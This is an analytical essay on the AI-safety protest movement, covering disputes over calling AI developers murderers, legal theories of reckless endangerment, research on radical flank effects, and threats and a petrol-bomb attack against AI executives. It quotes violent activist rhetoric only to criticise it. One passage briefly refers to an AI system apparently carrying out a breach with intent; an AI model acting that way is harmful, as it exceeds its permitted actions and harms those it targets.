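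Barak is one person with a stake in the question, and he objected more to the Nazi comparison than to moral criticism in general. But Miller's plan depends on how people like Barak react, and Barak reported no shame.

A commenter who disliked Miller's methods still had little sympathy for Barak. The commenter argued that if their own beliefs about the risk were "even remotely correct", it was hard to avoid concluding that people at the labs were committing the greatest atrocity in history, and that Barak ought to see how a sane person could reach that conclusion. This seems right but incomplete. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more must regard the work as a grave matter, and the people doing it can't reasonably demand that critics treat it like any other job. How much blame each of them deserves also depends on what they know and why they do it.

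Developers can also ignore the stigma. A commenter called Knight argued that shame works only on a captive audience. Agrippa, on the other side, had credited social pressure from people worth impressing for Agrippa's own veganism. Both could be right, which would be a problem for Miller, because condemnation from rationalists and effective altruists would most affect developers who care what those communities think, many of whom went into AI because they were worried about it. It would have little effect on those who find the whole idea silly. In Agrippa's thread, a defender of safety-minded staff warned that if they left, less cautious people would replace them.

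Stigma from the general public would not have this problem, but Miller and Knight disagreed about whether the public was ready. Knight said that calling someone evil starts a "moral-duel", in which onlookers must decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person, and that a small movement can expect to lose. Miller replied that most people were already worried about AI but didn't know they were the majority. Knight had cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed.

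Another commenter pointed out that vegans who call meat-eating murder are accusing nearly everyone, whereas calling the race to superintelligence murder accuses only a few researchers and funders. Knight conceded this, but thought that campaigns against comparable technologies had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, so attacks on researchers were "sort of untested". The survey doesn't establish Miller's majority either, because people can want governments to reduce a danger without thinking that the engineers are wicked.

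Yudkowsky describes another weakness of shaming individuals in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. Researchers who quit are also replaceable, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". On that view, stigma could slow AI only by shrinking the total supply of people willing to build it, or by helping to pass a law.

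### What a developer owes

Drake, a commenter who works on capabilities at Anthropic, gave the fullest defence of AI company staff. Drake wrote that most of them fall somewhere between an ordinary person with a vague story about doing good and a principled person trying hard to improve the world. Drake believed that working at Anthropic overall reduced the risk of extinction, but saw about a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake".

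Miller called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, he said, and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. Drake answered that this comparison is no basis for judging the character of people who don't share Miller's beliefs about AI, just as the later consequences of communism don't show that the people who spread it in the late nineteenth century were unusually evil. Pace objected that ignorance doesn't cancel responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam has to help repair the damage, Pace said, and people who seek great power have a duty to find out what it will do.

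Drake then agreed that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a fair charge against many people at the labs, and a serious one. This was about as close as the two sides came to agreeing. Drake's concession gives Miller grounds to condemn many of these people, but not to call them "evil".

### Critch on the making of enemies

The mathematician Andrew Critch, in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), objected to a wider range of speech. He distinguished conflict, in which the parties may still be looking for a solution that suits them both, from enmity, in which they have stopped looking. He argued that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. In his view, if people say often enough that two groups want to destroy each other, the groups start to believe it and each becomes more willing to attack.

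Critch explains the mechanism using utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is for someone. Suppose Alice decides that Bob's utility is exactly the negative of hers. Every outcome that is better for her must then be worse for him by the same amount, so no bargain can benefit both and she has no reason to look for one. If she is wrong about Bob, she misses bargains that would have benefited them both.

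He gives examples of the behaviour, ordered from harmless to worst. In the most harmless, somebody privately asks Alice whether two leaders hate each other, and she says she isn't sure. It is worse if she tells an unconnected colleague that they do, worse still if she tells colleagues with ties to the two groups, and worse again if she says it in a meeting with both groups present. In the worst example, she announces in a prominent social media post that one leader "hates you and wants to destroy you". The ranking depends on the audience and emphasis as well as the claim. Reichstadter's "These people want to see you dead" would rank among the worst.

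Critch thought perhaps hundreds of people promoted enmity around AI to some degree, and that activists were especially prone to it because stories about enemies attract attention. His public example was Yudkowsky, who had told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

Critch believes that such speech raises the overall risk from AI, but he argued only that a harmful pathway exists. That pathway is most plausible when both sides command real force, as with a military and the companies that build its AI. A group the size of Stop AI can't start a catastrophe by hating OpenAI. If its language does harm, it will more likely be by hardening opinion inside the companies or influencing a person who acts alone.

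Commenters raised two objections. The first was that enmity is often already one-sided, and a group that hasn't noticed it is being treated as an enemy may need a warning. Gabriel Alfour, in *How to think about enemies*, makes a similar complaint about nice, clever people who refuse on principle to see anyone as an enemy and suffer for it. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but thought Yudkowsky was stirring up both camps. The objection would support Stop AI's language only if AI developers were hostile to the public, but most of the evidence in these threads is of people who are indifferent, mistaken or willing to gamble.

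The other objection was that anyone who follows Critch's advice will sometimes have to suppress the truth. The commenter cited Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose relationship seemed to have gone well beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers hold summits and researchers write plans on the assumption that the two can work together. If everybody who knows otherwise keeps quiet to avoid promoting enmity, those plans will fail. This is a serious drawback, and Critch's advice explicitly covers statements that the speaker confidently believes. But the objection defends only accurate statements, so it doesn't justify saying "want to see you dead".

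In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), written after an attack on Altman's home, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked people to stop calling anyone a murderer or evil over AI, even if they think the words are accurate. He saw nothing wrong with saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because that describes cause and effect without assigning blame. His rule excludes a few words but leaves the warning intact, so it gives up much less truth than Critch's.

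### From murder to manslaughter

One of Critch's readers rejected this. In wording preserved in an earlier copy of the thread, the reader argued that nobody seeks a mutually beneficial arrangement with a person who is "currently attempting murder", and that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies if they won't stop.

The replier accepted that someone had to stop them but said that the analogy confused being on the other side of a conflict with valuing murder for its own sake, to the point of carrying on even after getting everything one claimed to want. The replier also worried about the word's effect on developers and asked critics not to "write to their identity slot". A developer who came to think "I am a murderer" might feel free to do other things that murderers do, and a colleague who might have changed the developer's mind might decide that there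 was no point in trying.

The first commenter thought this unlikely, and would have counted it a win if someone quit AI and then felt free to do lesser wrongs. The person who replied worried more about developers who stay, accept the label, and then behave worse. Neither offered evidence about how developers respond, so this remains a guess, but it seems more likely that a developer would stop trying than embrace being a villain.

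Readers were divided over the comment. One who had strongly downvoted it was alarmed to find that everyone else's votes came to +18 for quality and +2 for agreement. The commenter later replaced the attempted murder analogy with one about a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. This analogy is much better because the scientist may want the subjects to live.

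Someone in the thread had already proposed "mass manslaughterer" as more accurate than "mass murderer". The main charges differ roughly as follows.

| Charge | State of mind | Must somebody have died? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder | Intends to kill | No |
| Murder through conscious disregard for life | Knows that the act endangers life and does it anyway | Yes |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Has no intent to kill but is grossly careless of life | Yes |
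| Reckless endangerment | Knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk with other people's lives | No |

"Manslaughterer" describes the builders' state of mind better, but it still assumes deaths that haven't happened. Miller remarked that if superintelligence does kill everyone, nobody will be left to prosecute. Reckless endangerment is the only charge in the table that requires neither a death nor an intent to kill. Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, uses the term in *Holly's basilisk* (2026), where she imagines future "Berkeley trials" at which the companies' record looks like "an obvious pattern of reckless endangerment".

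### Recklessness and honest disagreement

The EA Forum post *Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI that may cause human extinction?* describes a hypothetical company that knows the danger, means no harm and tells no outsiders about the risk. A respondent suggested that reckless endangerment or anti-terrorism law might apply, then asked how much expert agreement a court would need before it called an activity dangerous. The respondent added that the question mattered in practice because protesters were facing jail for trying to stop OpenAI and planned to plead necessity. Neither writer claimed to be a lawyer, and they did not settle the question.

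*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* (2026), a LessWrong post also by a non-lawyer, explains why such a case would be hard to win. American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people and prefer to punish conduct that resembles something that already has. Easy cases include a driver who flees the police with an unwilling passenger and a builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge. The post compares the way AI companies work to the second case. It concludes that a suit could succeed if the facts about AI's dangers were widely accepted, but those facts are most of what the two sides dispute.

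More dramatic charges, such as treason or sedition, are less likely to succeed. *AI Labs Wouldn't be Convicted of Treason or Sedition* points out that the United States has convicted fewer than twelve people of treason in its history, and that prosecutors can't prove a conspiracy by "piling inference upon inference". The unpredictability of generative AI is what most frightens Stop AI, but according to Just Security it arguably makes developers harder to convict, because the law typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully.

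One commenter under Critch's post disliked hearing people called evil for assessing a risk differently, and saw a great difference between building a technology to kill everyone and building it in the belief that it will improve the world. A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be negligent but isn't reckless, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk. But people can sincerely believe what suits them, and another participant cited Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

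But many developers agree that the risk is real. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees are generally more concerned. Developers like these can't plead ignorance, so a legal test of recklessness is in this respect harder on those who worry most and talk most openly about the danger than on those who dismiss it.

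AI builders have to argue that the risk is justified. Drake argued that it is because Anthropic's work makes extinction less likely than it would otherwise be, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. Elmore calls this the "Anthropic Defense", sums it up as "the counterfactual made me do it", and compares it to the Nuremberg defendants' plea that they were following orders. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the claim to have reduced the danger, if true, would be a real justification. But unlike the surgeon's patient, the public was never asked to consent, and the companies' claim that a rival would have done worse is very hard to check.

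Some reformers would hold AI companies liable regardless of what their developers were thinking. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, another LessWrong post from 2026, proposes that courts ask whether the AI system acted with intent and, if so, treat that intent as the company's. OpenAI would then be liable for the Hugging Face breach as though it had done the hacking itself. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* describes a new offence of failing to prevent harm, for which prosecutors would have to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's systems. Either reform might make companies more careful, but prosecutors could use it only after something had gone wrong, whereas Yudkowsky wants a law that halts the growth of AI capabilities beforehand.

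## What studies and events show about radical groups' effect on moderates

When LessWrong users discussed picketing OpenAI, one warned that a protest would make the company harden its position and cooperate less on safety. A supporter replied that the movement needed both quiet influence and protest, and cited evidence for a positive radical flank effect. A PauseAI volunteer later argued on the same site that radicals and moderates could work as a "pincer movement", with radicals preparing an audience for moderates to persuade. If that is right, Stop AI helps PauseAI, much as Petillo suggested when he defended disruption.

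Barak, the OpenAI alignment researcher, thinks that radicals often hurt their causes, and that even those who turn out to be right may have delayed the result. He cited David Shor, a political analyst who faced a backlash for making this point about the civil rights movement. Shor had shared political scientist Omar Wasow's study of 1960s protests. According to *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), Wasow found that violent protests shifted public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and led more white people to vote Republican. But he also found that peaceful protests helped the cause, so his study is not evidence against peaceful tactics such as sitting down in front of a gate.

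Other critics worry more about engineers than about voters. In the EA Forum thread *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a commenter feared that a blockade could turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue and make alignment research look crazy. The commenter called this a unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic few may take a risky action that most others who considered it decided against, and everyone bears the consequences.

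### Experiments on radical tactics

A protest can change support for the group that carries it out, for more moderate groups, and for the policy they all want. Distinguishing these three effects resolves much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the best-known test. The researchers had 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and that some of its activists advocated violence. The researchers also varied the first group's demands, from better treatment of farm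 animals to a complete end to eating animals.

In one experiment, support for a moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when a second group used radical tactics, and 5.01 when it didn't. Radical tactics lowered support for the second group from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. In another experiment, 1,656 people read about two climate groups, and support for the moderate one averaged 73 out of 100 when the other used radical tactics and 69 when it didn't. Both moderate groups' gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

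Simpson and his co-authors attribute the moderate group's gain in support to a contrast effect. People singing outside a factory farm look more reasonable when compared with people throwing entrails, so readers identify with them more. The radical group's demands, unlike its tactics, made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI's call for a temporary pause look sensible, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban won't do so by itself.

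*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), an earlier paper co-written by two of the same researchers, reported less favourable results. In all six experiments, actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. Observers thought the actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the activists, and so identified with them less. An earlier draft, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, also found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed such tactics won popular support.

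Several teams have since run similar experiments. Dasch and colleagues had British and American participants read invented news stories about movements that were peaceful, violent or mixed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. Joly and colleagues (2025) tested obstructive climate protests in Germany. Nylund and colleagues compared peaceful rallies with blockades and spray paint, as Anthropocene Magazine describes in *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Vandeweerdt and a co-author used 100 real British news articles in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*.

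| Study | Participants | Radical group | Moderate group or wider movement | Cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399, according to the website Psyciencia | Lost support | Moderate group not tested | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 1,116 and 1,656 | Lost support | Moderate group gained slightly | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 in Britain, 455 in the US | Lost support in the American experiment | Moderate group gained in the British experiment | Not tested |
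| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | 8,001 in France | Lost support | No gain for the moderate group; fewer people willing to join the movement | Lost support |
| Joly and colleagues | German public | Tactics disliked | Not tested | No significant change |
| Nylund and colleagues | 178 Australian students, 511 people in Britain | Lost support | No loss found for the wider movement | No loss found |
| Vandeweerdt and co-author | 3,222 in Britain | Not reported | Fewer people called themselves environmentalists | Gained support |

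Studies most consistently find that radical tactics make the people who use them less popular. The evidence that moderates benefit is much weaker. The French experiment, the largest, included an office occupation, which is close to what Stop AI does, and found no benefit for the moderate group. Support fell more as the actions became more severe, so blocking an office door probably reduces support for a movement less than blocking a railway.

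The effect on support for policy is harder to judge. Vandeweerdt and her co-author reported a 3% rise in support for environmental policies, from a baseline of 47%, and a 5% fall in the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists, from 54%. They thought the policy result mattered more, but only six of the twelve colleagues they asked agreed. One chose the fall in identity, and five couldn't decide. They also compared readers with people who had read no article, so part of the gain may come from reminding people about the environment. News coverage of a peaceful march might do the same.

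### Surveys around real protests

Experiments with invented groups may not show how people react to real disruption. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, commissioned a survey just before the campaign and surveyed 1,415 of the same people again afterwards. It described the results in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Sustainability*.

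Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. Increased awareness had a slightly negative link with support for climate policies, but the link was not statistically significant. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked Friends of the Earth becoming less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil.

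This is good evidence that the blockade did not greatly harm Friends of the Earth, but weaker evidence that it helped. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and the protests. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should also have affected views on policy, whereas awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked only to support for the charity. This weakens the objection, but people can come to support a familiar charity without changing their minds about petrol cars. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made respondents see more contrast between them.

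Other evidence suggests that backlash is often limited or brief. Social Change Lab's surveys around an earlier round of Just Stop Oil protests, in April 2022, found no loss of support for climate policy. *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, also from Social Change Lab, reported that disruptive animal rights protests can damage attitudes in the short term, but that the damage seems to fade. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cited Insulate Britain. The group made itself unpopular by blocking major roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

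Historical studies are also mixed. Herbert Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations in the 1960s as radical ones appeared. Erica Chenoweth, whose research Stop AI uses to justify its strategy, and Kurt Schock studied armed groups that operated alongside mass non-violent campaigns and found no significant effect in either direction.

### What carries over to AI

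Moderates are less likely to benefit from Stop AI than from Just Stop Oil. More than 92% of British adults in the M25 survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, while Stop AI's press conference drew one news outlet. A group few people have heard of can't do much to change how the public sees moderate groups. Social Change Lab also cautions that the positive effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

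Many people can't tell AI protest groups apart. In a LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a commenter argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US would share a reputation unless one changed its name, whatever disclaimers they issued. Stop AI and PauseAI have the same problem to a lesser degree. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit to moderates could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the radical and moderate groups are the same. They also suspect that their experiments made a benefit more likely, because participants read about both groups in quick succession. Someone who reads about a blockade and then, months later, about PauseAI may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble.

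The closest study of AI campaigning tested messages, not radical groups. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The low score for extinction is a problem for Stop AI's recruitment, but PauseAI and Yudkowsky rely on the same warning. The study doesn't show whether a blockade would make that warning more or less persuasive when it comes from them.

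None of these studies tests an accusation like "attempted murder" separately from disruptive tactics. Dasch and colleagues defined radicals by their actions, not their words or demands. The earlier draft by Feinberg and colleagues counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, but grouped it with blocking traffic and damaging property. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) examined the words the media use about climate activists, not those activists use about their opponents. So Miller and his critics have almost no direct evidence about whether moral condemnation works.

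The experiments and surveys also sampled students and the general public, not AI company staff or officials. Engineers at OpenAI work in the building being blockaded, and there is no reason to assume they react like people who read about a protest aimed at someone else. An official who hears from both Stop AI and PauseAI might find PauseAI sensible by comparison, or might stop taking calls from either. Barak's reaction to being compared with Eichmann is a useful anecdote, but it shows how one employee responded to words on a forum, not to a blockade.

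### The Kirchner episode

According to Stop AI's public statement, in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a fellow member who had refused him access to the group's money. The victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI kept him away from the funds, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. When members met him later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. They didn't think he was an immediate threat and stayed in touch until the evening of 20 November. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him, and they warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

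That same morning the police received a call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, but no attack followed. Goldman reports that callers told officers Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the offices and "murder people". On a police recording, an officer said the suspect might have bought weapons. According to WIRED, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, and later to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company logo when they left.

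PauseAI US quickly distanced itself from Stop AI. In a statement, it condemned violence and threats "categorically" and said that the two groups had not worked together since Stop AI was founded. Besides the rules on signs and blocked pavements, it described a ban on hyperbolic or figurative language that anyone could take as a threat. It described its aim as "to deliver a moral message, never a threat", and said that it plans its protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff on site.

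These rules cover more than violence. Reichstadter's remark about AGI developers having "a bullet put through their head" would plainly break them, and the phrase "attempted murder of everyone" probably would too. The public may still miss the distinction. WIRED's report on the lockdown listed Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI in one sentence as groups that had protested outside AI offices.

One EA Forum commenter objected to the end of Stop AI's statement. The statement told Kirchner, the group's co-founder, that the group cared about him and that he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", then ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." The commenter called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might hurt them, and thought that his work on AI had to be over for good. Another user replied that Stop AI presumably meant only that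 he hadn't yet seriously harmed anybody.

The criticism of the slogan is fair, because frightened employees could easily take it as a threat. The appeal to Kirchner is easier to defend, since telling a man in crisis that he can still turn back may make him less dangerous. Stop AI also deserves credit for warning the police and the companies even though this hurt its own reputation, and its critics could hardly have asked it to do more after the assault.

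### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had written blog posts about the risk of extinction from AI.

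Both groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. His known links to them were slight. The longer one was to PauseAI, whose public Discord chat server he had joined about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages there, and in December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that he stopped posting there, several months before the attack.

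Elmore was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She told Goldman that critics had "really smeared" PauseAI with a connection to it. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, had predicted this problem when he argued that a popular movement would expose reasonable safety organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". But PauseAI's association with Moreno-Gama came through its own chat server, not through Stop AI. Strict rules didn't stop him from joining, and PauseAI would have faced awkward questions even if Stop AI had never existed.

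Transformer found that people in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders celebrated it on social media. Mowshowitz responded by asking people to stop using words like "murderer". Yudkowsky argued in the LessWrong post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, even if someone abandoned every moral scruple. He argued that others would carry on the work, as they would if researchers quit, and that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. He added that movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. People who believe AI developers are murderers can still accept this argument, so it is a more robust safeguard than asking them to think better of the developers.

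Moderate organisations have had trouble with their own speakers too. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced from a podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" was to go to AI labs around the country and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public should shut the work down.

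Weiss-Blatt blames a wider group than Stop AI. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant warnings of imminent extinction from prominent figures such as Yudkowsky drive someone "to extreme action". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and argued that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

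Weiss-Blatt's explanation is possible. A young man who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family may conclude that attacking them is self-defence, and Critch's warning about enmity describes a similar path. But angry or unstable people may also seek out a movement that already matches their fears, and they would then turn up in its forums whether or not its rhetoric changed what they did. Many other people have read the same warnings without attacking anyone. To show that the rhetoric increased violence, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't encounter it, and two cases can't provide that comparison.

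The details of the cases don't settle the question either. Kirchner helped create Stop AI's harshest language, but the only violence the group reported was against another activist, over money. The traces Moreno-Gama left don't show whether anything he read on either forum influenced him. Within 48 hours of the petrol bomb attack, police arrested two other people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Altman is a famous billionaire, and people may hate him for many reasons.

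Stop AI's defenders have an untested theory that protest can divert people from violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, said that after the attack it was even more important "to give people something other than violence to do". Other activists have continued to protest since the attack. In August 2026 thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until they were removed (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). In October a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development and included a rally outside OpenAI (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). Nobody knows how many of these protesters would otherwise have turned to violence.
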